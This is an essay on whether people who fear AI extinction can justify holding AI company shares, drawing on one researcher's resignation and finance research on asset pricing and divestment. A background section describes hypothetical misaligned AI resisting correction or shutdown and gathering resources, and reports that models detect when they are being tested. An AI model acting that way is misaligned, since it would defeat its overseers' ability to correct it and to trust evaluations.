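# May AI safety researchers profit from AI company shares if they think AI could cause extinction?

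## The question and the background it needs

Some people who work to reduce the dangers of advanced AI also own shares in the companies that build it, and some of them think the technology could kill everyone. Defenders of the practice argue that one investor's shares make almost no difference to a company and that the money will be useful if AI becomes dangerous. Critics reply that owning the shares funds or endorses the danger, biases the owner's judgement and damages the owner's credibility. In late 2026, the case of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, brought the dispute into the newspapers.

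Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on 8 September 2026. In a post on X, he accused Anthropic and his earlier employer OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He kept his OpenAI shares, and the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why at Stanford University on 9 November. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money", said that he liked money, and added that he would donate it if he thought for a moment that doing so would change anything. People mocked him on social media, and a few days later he promised the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, without naming any. *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Standard, describes the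 pledge. Coxon has not disclosed the size of his stake.

Accounts of Coxon's service differ a little. Huamani (2026), for the Associated Press, reports that he spent three years in total at OpenAI and Anthropic, while AFP reports three years at OpenAI and then a few months at Anthropic. He started at OpenAI in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, so the two versions may be only months apart. Coxon gave the fullest account of his Anthropic shares to Axios, which Mills (2026) published as *Scoop*. He said that he had worked there for four months, that employees needed six before their shares vested, and that he left with none. Coxon himself is the source for the six-month rule. AFP's statement that he left before his shares "fully" vested is compatible with his account. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*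 mentions a one-year mark that he did not reach, which is true but is not the rule he described.

For nearly all of this time he was not an AI safety researcher, even if the term covers anyone, inside or outside an AI company, whose work is to study, evaluate or reduce the dangers of advanced AI. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. A friend once tried to talk him out of it, arguing that it could be dangerous for the world. He moved to safety work only a week before he resigned, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). His case is still useful because he said publicly both that he feared extinction and that he wanted to keep the money.

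### Shares, markets and vesting

A share is a fraction of a company's ownership. It entitles its owner to the same fraction of whatever the company pays out to shareholders, and usually to a vote. Its price depends on what investors expect the company to earn. "AI shares" are shares in companies that advance AI capabilities: model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, chip makers, and the large technology firms that fund the developers.

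Who receives the money from a share purchase depends on the market. In the primary market, a company sells new shares and keeps the proceeds. If it sells a million shares at $100 each, it raises $100 million to spend on chips and staff. If a buyer later resells one of those shares for $150 in the secondary market, the $150 goes to that seller and the company receives nothing.

The company still has an interest in the second price. It can now raise another $100 million by selling about 667,000 new shares instead of a million, so its existing owners give up less of the company. Economists would say that its cost of capital, the return it must offer investors to raise money, has fallen. Much of the argument about public shares depends on a separate question, which is how far a single buyer can move the price.

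Many people own shares in AI companies through index funds, without having chosen them. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500, normally in proportion to each company's market value. If a chip maker accounts for 7 percent of the index, a saver with $10,000 in the fund owns $700 of its shares.

Employees of AI companies usually get their shares differently, as part of their pay. The company promises them shares, which vest (become the employee's property) in instalments over several years. Traditionally, nothing vests until an employee has completed a full year, a threshold known as a cliff. Under a common schedule, the first quarter of the shares vests on that day. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes OpenAI's move to vesting from the first day as a way to compete for engineers,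 and *The Information's Tech Pay Survey Shows Power Shift to Employees* (Varnham O'Regan and Krouse) reports that the one-year cliff was becoming less common at technology companies generally. An employee who leaves before the cliff gets none of the promised shares, while one who leaves after it keeps those that have vested, as Coxon did on leaving OpenAI.

Divestment means selling an asset, or refusing to buy it, for moral or strategic reasons. A researcher who sells an index fund because it contains AI companies, rather than because prices look too high, is divesting.

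### Why some researchers fear extinction

The fear is about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend and would not endorse. Developers train a modern system by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its aims in directly, so a system can behave well in training without having the aim they intended. A system with the wrong aim would have reason to avoid correction or shutdown, which would stop it from achieving that aim. It would also have reason to acquire money, computers and influence, which help with almost any aim. This would be a nuisance in a weak system, but if the system were more capable than its makers, people could permanently lose control and die because they stood in its way or because it used up what they need to live. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Coxon read at school,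 made a version of this argument famous.

Two features of current AI development make the worry more pressing for those who share it. The first, which Coxon described to Mills, is that models now detect when they are being tested, so passing a test is weaker evidence. The second is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with little human involvement. Coxon told AFP that it could compress decades of research into months, which would leave little time to notice a mistake. These concerns do not imply that today's systems are about to kill anyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called the risk from current models "low", according to The Standard's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026).

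Hubinger is much less comfortable about future systems. Stanciuc reports that he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. According to Free Press Journal, Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 percent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Both figures are personal judgements, with no past cases to base them on. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible.

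### Four questions in one

Whether somebody with such beliefs may rationally profit from AI shares is four questions in one, and all four came up in the exchange at Stanford.

One question is whether holding the shares serves the holder's own interest. "I like money" answers only this question, and doesn't automatically settle even that one, because a share that pays only in futures where its owner is dead or has no use for money is worth little to that owner, whatever its market price.

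A second question is whether holding the shares helps prevent extinction. The answer depends on whether the good the money does when spent outweighs the help the company gets and the influence the holder loses, not on the holder's comfort. Coxon was addressing this question when he said he would donate if donating changed anything.

Whether holding the shares is morally permissible doesn't depend only on whether it causes harm. "Blood money" refers to a wrong in how money was made, and a person can think it wrong to profit from endangering everyone even if the profit causes no extra danger. A holding might also do a tiny amount of harm and still be permissible, as driving to work is.

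The holder's job also matters. Reich pressed Coxon on whether his stake undermined his credibility when he spoke about the dangers of AI, which was a question about his role as a public witness more than about his character. This concern is usually called a conflict of interest, meaning a personal stake that could bias a judgement others rely on, whether or not it does. For example, a large block of one developer's shares would be a bad fit for a government official who tests AI models before release. The shares may be a good investment, the official may plan to give every dollar away, and the official's judgement may be unbiased, but the developer's competitors and the public have no way to check that it is.

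### The defence in five premises

Defenders of holding AI shares seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it comes to five premises:

1. The shares pay in situations where the holder can use the money.
2. Holding them hardly helps the company.
3. So small a contribution does not make holding wrong.
4. Money will do much good in a critical period, and AI shares supply it then.
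5. The cost to judgement and credibility is smaller than the gain.

"Hardly helps" in premise 2 refers to counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would happen otherwise. If another investor would have bought the same shares at nearly the same price, buying them has almost no impact. The critical period in premise 4 is the months or years before and during the arrival of AI systems able to threaten human control.

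Which premises a shareholder needs depends on what they claim. Someone who claims only that the shares are good for their owner needs premise 1. Someone who adds that owning them is not wrong also needs premise 3, which relies on premise 2. The ambitious claim is that a person who fears extinction does more good by holding AI shares than by avoiding them. This requires premises 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus premise 3 if holding the shares is also to be permissible.

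The ambitious version of the defence holds that a stake can be too small to matter to the company and still large enough to matter to the world. These claims are consistent, because a $10,000 purchase in the secondary market may give the company a benefit worth a few cents, or nothing, while the holder receives any gain in full and can give all of it to a cause. But both effects are small relative to the problem, so the defence has to show that the good outweighs the harm, not just that the harm is negligible.

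Coxon could not have used this version of the argument at Stanford, because he had just said that giving the money away would change nothing. That amounts to rejecting premise 4, and it left his own interest as the reason to hold the shares. His later pledge makes more sense if he thought giving the money away would change something, though he may have just wanted his credibility back.

Critics deny different premises, so a reply that works against one critic often fails against another.

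Critics of premise 1 argue that nobody would collect on AI shares in a catastrophe, and that extra wealth may matter much less than it does now if AI goes very well. Critics of premise 2 point to the effect of share purchases on a company's cost of capital, the combined effect of many holders who reason the same way, and the purchases that do give the company money. The objection to premise 3 is purely moral and can accept the financial arguments about tiny effects. On this view, even a tiny contribution can leave someone with some complicity, the moral responsibility for taking part in a wrong that others carry out.

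Premise 4 faces two objections. The first comes from Coxon, who told AFP that only political action will slow the companies and that too little time remains for safety research. This is an argument against spending the money on research, but not necessarily against spending it on politics. The second objection concerns timing. The Next Web, in a 2026 article on Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, notes that the next tier of money for the field comes from shares in the companies whose systems the grantees examine. If AI shares fell sharply, the budget for checking those companies would fall too, perhaps when it was most needed. Reich's objection was to premise 5, and Coxon conceded that giving up the shares would make his arguments easier to make.

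All of this assumes that helping an AI company is bad. Some people at Anthropic would disagree. By Coxon's account, they believe they must build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. A shareholder who agrees with them might be glad to help the company. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

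### Ways of owning AI shares, from weakest to strongest

The premises are much easier to defend for some holdings than for others. The table lists the holdings from easiest to hardest.

| Exposure | Who receives the buyer's money | The holder's tie to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Index fund | Other investors, in almost every trade | Slight; the holder did not choose the company and can sell at any time |
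| Chosen public shares | Other investors | Deliberate, and as large as the holder makes it; easy to sell |
| Shares bought at a stock market listing | The company, for the new shares it sells; earlier owners, for any that they sell | Deliberate; usually easy to sell afterwards |
| Private funding round | Mostly the company | Deliberate and often large; hard to sell |
| Employee shares | Nobody, as a rule; the holder pays in work | Often most of the holder's wealth, alongside a salary from the same company; hard to sell before a listing |

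The big change in the funding column comes at the listing, when a company's shares begin to trade on a stock exchange, as Anthropic's did in November 2026. The company can gain directly from that row down, while in the rows above it the money circulates among investors.

Employee shares are hard to rank against other holdings. Investors in a private round fund the company most directly, because they give it cash that it can spend on the next model. Employees give it no cash, but a company that pays them partly in shares saves cash on wages and gets their labour, which may matter far more than any sum they could invest. The shares also tie employees' wealth to a company whose conduct they may need to criticise. Those ties are strongest where this dispute is most active. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and early employees of a successful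 company tend to own the largest stakes.

Coxon's OpenAI holding began in the last row of the table and has since moved partway back up. He no longer works for the company, and if he sells, the money will come from another investor, so OpenAI will have the same amount of money whether he keeps the shares, sells them or gives them away. Field's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* reports that current and former employees can now donate shares to charity, which gives him one way to keep his promise. Until somebody sells the shares, the size of his gift to AI safety will rise and fall with the value of OpenAI.

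## Whether the shares can pay someone who expects extinction

If AI kills everyone, AI shares will be worth nothing to their owners, but so will government bonds, gold and houses. The prospect of extinction therefore gives nobody a reason to hold one of these assets instead of another. Savers can compare them across only the futures in which someone is alive to spend the money.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) formalizes this point. In standard finance theory, an asset's price is the sum of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability and by how much investors would value an extra dollar in that situation. If investors put no value on payoffs after extinction, the second weight is zero for those payoffs whatever the asset, so the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on the other outcomes.

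A person can consistently fear AI and own shares in AI companies. The two often go together, because an AI system has to be very capable before it can threaten everyone, and companies that build such systems may earn a lot before any catastrophe. *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) splits the worriers' thesis into two claims: AI capabilities will accelerate in a transformative way, and this has a non-trivial chance of leading to extinction. The second claim drives their policy proposals, but the first matters more to an investor. Yglesias writes that, in market terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

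### An invented example

How many shares a worried saver should own is a harder question. This example uses made-up numbers to help answer it. Over the next ten years, there is a 50% chance of slow AI progress, a 30% chance of fast progress without extinction, and a 20% chance of fast progress that ends in extinction. The payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome after ten years | Probability | $1 in AI shares becomes | $1 in an index fund becomes |
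|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, extinction | 20% | Nothing of use | Nothing of use |
| Fast progress, survival | 30% | $10 | $4 |
| Slow progress | 50% | $0.80 | $1.80 |

The total probability of survival is 80 percent. If the saver survives, the probability of fast progress is 30/80, or 37.5 percent, and that of slow progress is 62.5 percent.

Assume also that the saver has logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction, so an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. If the saver puts a fraction *a* of the money in AI shares and the rest in the index fund, each dollar becomes 4 + 6*a* in the fast case and 1.8 − *a* in the slow case. The best *a* is the one that maximises

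0.375 × ln(4 + 6*a*) + 0.625 × ln(1.8 − *a*)

which is about 0.26. With 26 percent in AI shares, $10,000 grows to about $55,500 if progress is fast and $15,400 if it is slow. The index fund alone would give $40,000 or $18,000. The improvement is worth about as much to this saver as starting with 2.6 percent more money, which is not a great deal. Putting everything in AI shares would be worse than owning none, because the saver would lose money in the likelier case.

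If both survival probabilities are halved, to 15 percent for fast progress and 25 percent for slow, the probability of extinction rises to 60 percent. The best share of the savings to put in AI is still 26 percent, because the ratio between the two probabilities has not changed, but the saver should save less overall. If the saver divides the money between spending now and spending in ten years, and values the two equally apart from the chance of being dead, the best fraction to save is *S*/(1 + *S*), where *S* is the chance of survival. That fraction falls from 44 percent when the chance of survival is 80 percent to 29 percent when it is 40 percent.

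This result depends on the extra danger reducing both survival probabilities by the same proportion. Most people in this dispute think the danger comes from fast progress. If so, fear of extinction does change the mix, as the following variations on the example show.

| Extinction | Fast progress, survival | Slow progress, survival | Best share in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 26% |
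| 60% | 15% | 25% | 26% |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 4% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 98% |

The optimist in the first row agrees with the original saver about the speed of progress but sees no danger, and should own more than twice as much. If the danger in the fast case rises by ten points, as in the fourth row, the worried saver should own almost no AI shares beyond those already in the index fund. The saver in the last row expects to die but should own more AI shares, because that saver is nearly certain that progress will be fast, and so AI shares do well in most of the futures worth planning for.

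A high estimate of the chance of extinction therefore doesn't determine how much AI stock a person should own. Yglesias is right that worriers and enthusiasts may buy the same investments, but they should usually buy different amounts.

### Whether money would still matter

The example assumes the saver has a use for money if fast progress goes well. Andrews and Farboodi point out that investors might also put no value on extra wealth in a post-scarcity economy, where everyone can consume without limit. If so, the saver has only slow progress to plan for, and in that case the index fund easily beats AI shares.

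The 2021 online discussion *We need a standard set of community advice* was about how to prepare financially for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly every task. One commenter argued that if AGI goes well, nothing else matters, and if it goes badly, everyone dies, so people who have already built careers around AGI should invest for the future in which it never comes. This is a serious objection to premise 1, and it applies especially to AI safety researchers, whose jobs already depend on AI being important.

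Others in the discussion doubted that money would lose its value. One argued that people will still want services from other people, and that those services will stay scarce however cheap everything else becomes. Another participant replied that such cases were a minor factor and that money would do far more good before AGI than after it, which is an argument about altruism rather than the owner's comfort.

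Fast progress could also make money more useful to an individual saver by taking away their wages. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this. In its main calibration, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household with 25 percent less. AI shares pay well just when the household is short of money. The paper calls for some caution, because AI agents wrote nearly all of it and Chen says in the preface that one of its propositions is wrong as stated, but the mechanism is simple enough not to depend on it. The best purely self-interested argument for AI shares rests on a middling future in which AI works and people and property rights survive, but wages disappear.

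### Betting on extinction

The economist Tyler Cowen has for years challenged people who expect doom to bet on it. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he quotes a reply from the writer Tom Chivers that he thinks misses the point. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against the market a terrible idea. He also sees some risk that AI kills everyone, in which case the bet would be pointless.

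Chivers is right about the most obvious bet, a short sale, in which an investor borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. In the invented example, a saver who shorts $1 of AI shares makes 20 cents if progress is slow, loses $9 if it is fast and people survive, and isn't alive to collect anything if humanity goes extinct. The short seller is betting on slow progress, which is nearly the opposite of what a worried person believes. A short seller who is eventually right can also go bankrupt first if prices rise in the meantime, as the blog Strange Loop Canon points out in working through the possible trades.

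Insurance against extinction could not pay out, because neither the claimant nor the insurer would exist afterward. For the same reason, a loan due after extinction could not be repaid.

Borrowing looks more promising, because the pessimist gets the money first. Suppose a pessimist borrows $10,000 from an optimist and promises to repay $20,000 in ten years. If everyone dies before then, the debt never falls due. But the optimist needs reason to expect repayment. A pessimist who spends the money may be unable to repay it, and one who sets aside $20,000 as security ties up more than they borrowed. People with steady incomes can spend some of their money sooner by taking a longer mortgage or putting less into a pension, though they can borrow only as much as lenders trust them to repay from future wages.

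Cowen suggests buying put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price until a certain date. If an index fund trades at $100, a put that lets its owner sell at $70 costs little, because the fund will probably never fall that far. If the fund drops to $40, the put is worth $30. Cowen would spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and keep the rest of the portfolio invested in rising markets. He argues that most bad scenarios include moments of great worry and catastrophe well before everyone dies, and that the owner could cash in the puts at those moments.

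Buying puts is a workable bet only on some kinds of catastrophe. A visible disaster has to frighten investors, the exchange has to keep working, and the owner needs enough time afterwards to use the money. Puts also pay if AI turns out to be a bubble and the market crashes, so whether someone buys them doesn't settle whether they expect extinction. But Cowen's question is fair to ask of someone who expects warning disasters.

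In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), Cowen describes a debate in Berkeley at which many of his opponents insisted that the end of the world would come as a complete surprise, because AGI would deceive people until then. He replied that they were therefore predicting that their own arguments would never persuade any marginal investor. If investors were persuaded, prices would move in advance and early believers could profit.

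This point has some merit but is weaker than it looks. An argument can be correct and still fail to persuade investors in time, particularly if AI is advancing quickly. Strange Loop Canon was initially sympathetic to Cowen but eventually conceded that people have very little to bet on if they can't say when or how the end will come. Investors who become convinced also have no reason to sell AI shares to buy bonds, since neither pays after extinction. They have a reason to save less and spend more, which would lower the prices of many assets together and show up most clearly in interest rates.

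A few other bets can pay out before extinction or if it never happens. Strange Loop Canon mentions bets on volatility, which pay when prices swing sharply in either direction, and on higher interest rates. A client with a few million dollars might persuade a bank to design a security for this purpose, at considerable expense. Yglesias knows people worried about AI who advise buying call options on index funds, which pay if the market rises sharply.

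### The argument from interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that if markets expected either an AI boom or extinction, real interest rates (rates after subtracting expected inflation) should already be high. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later, or to be dead, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

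In its simplest form the argument uses a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. *ρ* is how heavily they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *σ* at 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent, which is how Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well, gives 31 percent. If everyone shared the beliefs of the first saver in the invented example, a 20 percent chance of extinction over ten years would raise *ρ*, and therefore real rates, by about 2.2 percentage points before any effect from growth.

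The three economists checked whether growth and interest rates move together. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and ten other countries. They also combined ordinary bond yields with professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries. One extra percentage point of expected economic growth was associated with a real interest rate about 0.6 points higher in the inflation-linked data and about 0.2 points higher in the larger set.

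Evidence for the other half of the theory comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on schooling after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

The direction of these results supports the theory, but they are a weak guide to the size of the effect. Expected growth explained at most 27 percent of the variation in real interest rates in the better dataset and about 1 percent in the larger one. No country in either dataset had growth near 30 percent. The 2023 version was also preliminary, and its planned test of cause and effect using news about patents was unfinished.

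In their original post of January 2023, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was further off than many in the field believed or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have since risen. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thinks this shows that markets don't expect explosive growth soon, though he doubts that anyone could detect an expectation of 5 percent growth from interest rates.

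Some economists reject the link between AI and higher interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this could happen if AI shifts wealth towards households that own risky assets. Households that buy safe bonds would then expect to consume less, so they would save more. Chow and colleagues themselves allow for two exceptions. The prospect of either very good or very bad outcomes can lower rates, because people save as a precaution. And if growth brings a stream of new goods, people may never feel that they have enough, in which case a boom wouldn't raise rates, though the risk of extinction still would.

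Evidence on how bonds react to AI news does not fit the theory easily. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US government bond yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around the releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus brought forward their date for general AI. In a simple model, that pattern fits a fall in expected consumption growth, or a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or post-scarcity. It also fits the shift in wealth that Maresca describes, or a belief that AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

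The broader rise in rates doesn't seem to come from AI news either. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate, which is the real short-term rate that would remain after temporary disturbances passed. Estimates for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI news. Short windows can miss gradual changes in belief, and a Reuters columnist argued in 2026 that long-term bonds may finally be repricing to reflect AI spending.

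None of this shows that the worried shareholder is inconsistent. If the low interest rates of 2023 reflected good judgement by investors, they are a reason to doubt that dangerous AI is close, which weakens both the fear and the case for investing. If investors were underestimating AI, AI shares may have been too cheap, and someone who saw the danger early had a reason to buy them.

### Why AI shares may disappoint

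Someone who is right about AI can make money from AI shares only if they know something the price doesn't already reflect. In the invented example, if AI shares cost 22 percent more today and everything else stayed the same, the saver should own none beyond those in the index fund, even though the shares would still multiply by about eight in the fast case.

Chen's model gives one reason to expect high prices for AI shares, which is that many people may buy them as protection against losing their livelihoods. These buyers accept lower returns, much as homeowners accept an average loss on insurance. With a 1 percent yearly chance of a sudden leap in AI, AI shares in the model cost roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. The risk of extinction shrinks this premium because the shares offer no protection against extinction.

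Competition may pass the gains from AI to customers. If several companies sell about equally good systems, each has to keep its prices close to its costs, and the businesses that use AI get most of the benefit. Those costs are very large. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about double that. It warns that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Some shareholders could therefore lose their investment even if AI transforms the economy.

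The biggest winners may also be companies that ordinary savers can't invest in, or that don't exist yet. The person who started the 2021 discussion had put about $10,000 into Google, Microsoft and Facebook, in proportion to how many papers each had published at two leading AI conferences. This was a reasonable way to guess who would build AGI first, but it left out OpenAI, whose shares the public couldn't buy, and Nvidia, whose chips the whole industry came to need. Ordinary savers can buy shares in a developer like OpenAI once it lists on the stock market, but by then the price may already reflect much of its success.

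Shareholders may not be allowed to keep what their companies earn. Chow and colleagues note that a government might nationalise, or try to nationalise, a company that had built transformative AI, and that companies might promise in advance to give away profits above some limit. OpenAI had such a limit when they wrote. Taxes could have a similar effect. A person who expects AI to transform the economy has to explain why it would leave property law unchanged, and why voters would accept a small group of shareholders owning most of what AI produced.

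A share's price is what its future profits are worth today, and that value falls when interest rates rise. If AI raises both profits and interest rates, as Chow and colleagues expect, share prices could rise or fall.

Even a correct long-term forecast may not help predict returns over the next few years. A professional investor in the 2021 discussion argued that if AGI was 20 years away, it would hardly affect share prices over the next five years, and other factors would determine returns. Halperin thinks share prices reflect expectations further ahead than that, and describes shares as bets on the next 10 or 20 years. On either view, prices can fall sharply in the meantime. Cowen, writing in The Free Press, reports that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026. Savers who need their money during such a fall may have to sell at low prices,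 even if their long-term forecast is right.

Some people worried about AI have profited from AI shares, but their stories are weak evidence against these doubts. Yglesias says he did well by following advice from people worried about AI safety to buy Nvidia, and would also have made money if he had followed other advice to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in shares. Strange Loop Canon reports that people commonly answer Cowen's challenge by saying they bought Nvidia and got rich. These are individual cases from a period when AI shares rose a great deal, and people whose picks failed have less reason to write about them, so the stories don't show that the next buyer should expect a profit.

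## What buying a public company's shares does for the company

The people who got rich on Nvidia shares bought them from other investors, so they could have helped the company only by raising its share price. Premise 2 of the defence, that holding AI shares hardly helps the company, therefore depends on how much a purchase raises the price, how much more money the higher price leaves the company with, and how much of that money the company spends on AI.

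A higher share price can leave a company with more money. The company gets more for any new shares it sells. It also needs fewer shares to buy other companies or pay its staff. For example, an engineer who is due $300,000 in shares receives 1,000 of them at $300 each but only 750 at $400. Lenders may also charge the company slightly less interest, because a company that could raise money by selling shares is less likely to default.

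Each step between buying shares and faster AI development can fail. Other investors may sell until the price is back where it started. A company that sells no shares and borrows little gains almost nothing from a higher price. A company that does gain may pay the money out to shareholders, or already be building data centres as fast as the supply of chips and electricity allows.

### Whether the price moves

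Suppose professional investors think a share is worth $300, and a saver's purchase pushes its price to $300.10. The professionals can now sell for more than they think the share is worth, and their selling brings the price back down. The saver has paid slightly too much, the professionals have made a small profit, and the company has gained nothing. The economist James Miller made this argument on the online forum LessWrong. A participant in *Ethical AI investments?*, a 2023 discussion there, concluded that buying $1 of shares might just hand money to professional investors, which would be ethically neutral. The same participant asked where the boundary lies between tiny investors, who have no effect, and big investors, who have all of it, which is a good question because big investors' trades are made up of small ones.

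Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, argue that professionals do much less of this correcting than economists assume. Many funds have fixed rules about what they own. A fund that has to keep 80 percent of its money in shares can't sell them all when they become expensive, and a fund that owns only shares has no bonds to sell to buy more when they become cheap. Hedge funds have more freedom but hold less than 5 percent of the market. Demand for shares is therefore inelastic: investors barely change how much they hold when prices change, so a buyer has to push prices up a long way to find a seller. Gabaix and Koijen estimate that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the total value of the American stock market by about $5, with a range of $3 to $8.

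Most economists would not have guessed this. Before releasing the paper, Gabaix and Koijen asked people on Twitter and at an online finance seminar how much the market's value would change if a fund sold bonds to buy $1 billion of shares. They received 294 answers, and the median in both groups was zero.

The $5 estimate is for money that moves from bonds into the stock market as a whole, so it does not apply to a saver who sells part of an index fund to buy Microsoft, which brings in no new money. People who sell Microsoft shares can also replace them with shares in a fairly similar company, such as Alphabet, while people who give up shares altogether have to hold something very different. Both differences suggest a smaller effect for a single company.

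Gabaix and Koijen collect estimates of this smaller effect, mostly from cases in which a company joined a stock index and index funds had to buy its shares. In these estimates, buying 1 percent of a company's shares raises the share price by 0.7 to 2.5 percent. Gabaix and Koijen put the typical figure at about 1 percent, which means that $1 of purchases adds about $1 to the company's market value. The effect is near zero in standard financial models, as it is in Miller's argument. Studies of individual trades find an effect near 15 percent, but this is probably misleading because big investors split large orders into many small trades, so the price change after one trade also reflects the others.

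The figure probably differs between companies. In *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud derives a larger effect for shares whose prices swing a lot and a smaller one for heavily traded shares. Nvidia's shares have both features, so it's hard to tell from the theory whether buying them has a larger or smaller effect than usual.

Buying AI shares as a group may have an effect on their price between that of buying one company's shares and that of buying the whole market. Gabaix and Koijen cite three studies of broad categories of shares, such as small companies, in which each dollar of purchases added about $5 to the category's value. A saver who buys shares in chip makers, cloud companies and data-centre builders together is buying something like a category, and the sellers have fewer close substitutes to buy than if they had sold shares in only one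 company.

A company can't spend its market value. If a purchase adds $1 to Microsoft's market value, Microsoft's shareholders are $1 richer on paper, but Microsoft has the same amount of cash as before. So an effect of $1 per dollar doesn't by itself refute premise 2.

### From the share price to the cost of capital

Finance researchers have mostly studied this part of the chain by looking at divestment from polluters, tobacco companies and other businesses that some investors reject. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, compare a market in which nobody objects to any company with one in which some investors refuse to hold "dirty" companies. In the second market, the other investors have to own more of the dirty companies than they otherwise would. They accept this only if they expect a higher return, so the dirty companies' cost of capital goes up. The increase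 is approximately

*M* × *V* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

where *M* is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets and *V* is the dirty companies' share of the market's value. *γ* is the fraction of wealth that belongs to investors who refuse to hold them, and *ρ* is the correlation between the returns of dirty and clean companies. If the two groups rise and fall almost together, *ρ* is close to 1 and the increase is close to zero, because an investor who holds more of one and less of the other takes very little extra risk.

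In a talk also titled *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) set *M* at 6 percent, *V* at 27 percent, *γ* at 2 percent and *ρ* at 0.93 in the formula, and the cost of capital rose by 0.44 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a company that had to offer investors 8 percent would have to offer 8.0044 percent. When they raised *γ* to 33 percent, the highest estimate they found from the industry's own trade groups, the increase was 10.6 basis points. *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business interview with Berk, gives 8 basis points for a similar exercise. By Berk and van Binsbergen's calculation, socially conscious investors would need more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect.

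The formula gives an even smaller effect for AI. Suppose that people who fear extinction own 0.1 percent of all shares, which is probably too high, and that all of them refuse to hold AI companies. Suppose also that AI companies make up 35 percent of the market and that their returns have a correlation of 0.8 with those of the other companies. The AI companies' cost of capital would then rise by less than a tenth of a basis point. Wachter and Wachter cite forecasts that the five largest American technology firms would invest about $760 billion in 2026. Financing all of it would cost roughly $6 million more a year.

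But the model assumes that the remaining investors readily take up the shares, which Gabaix and Koijen dispute. If a share loses about 25 percent of its price for each percentage point added to its cost of capital, the model's rise of 0.44 basis points lowers the price by 0.11 percent. Investors with 2 percent of the wealth had to give up about 2 percent of the dirty companies' shares to cause this fall, so each dollar of selling removed about 5 cents of market value. Studies of single companies usually find an effect about 20 times as large.

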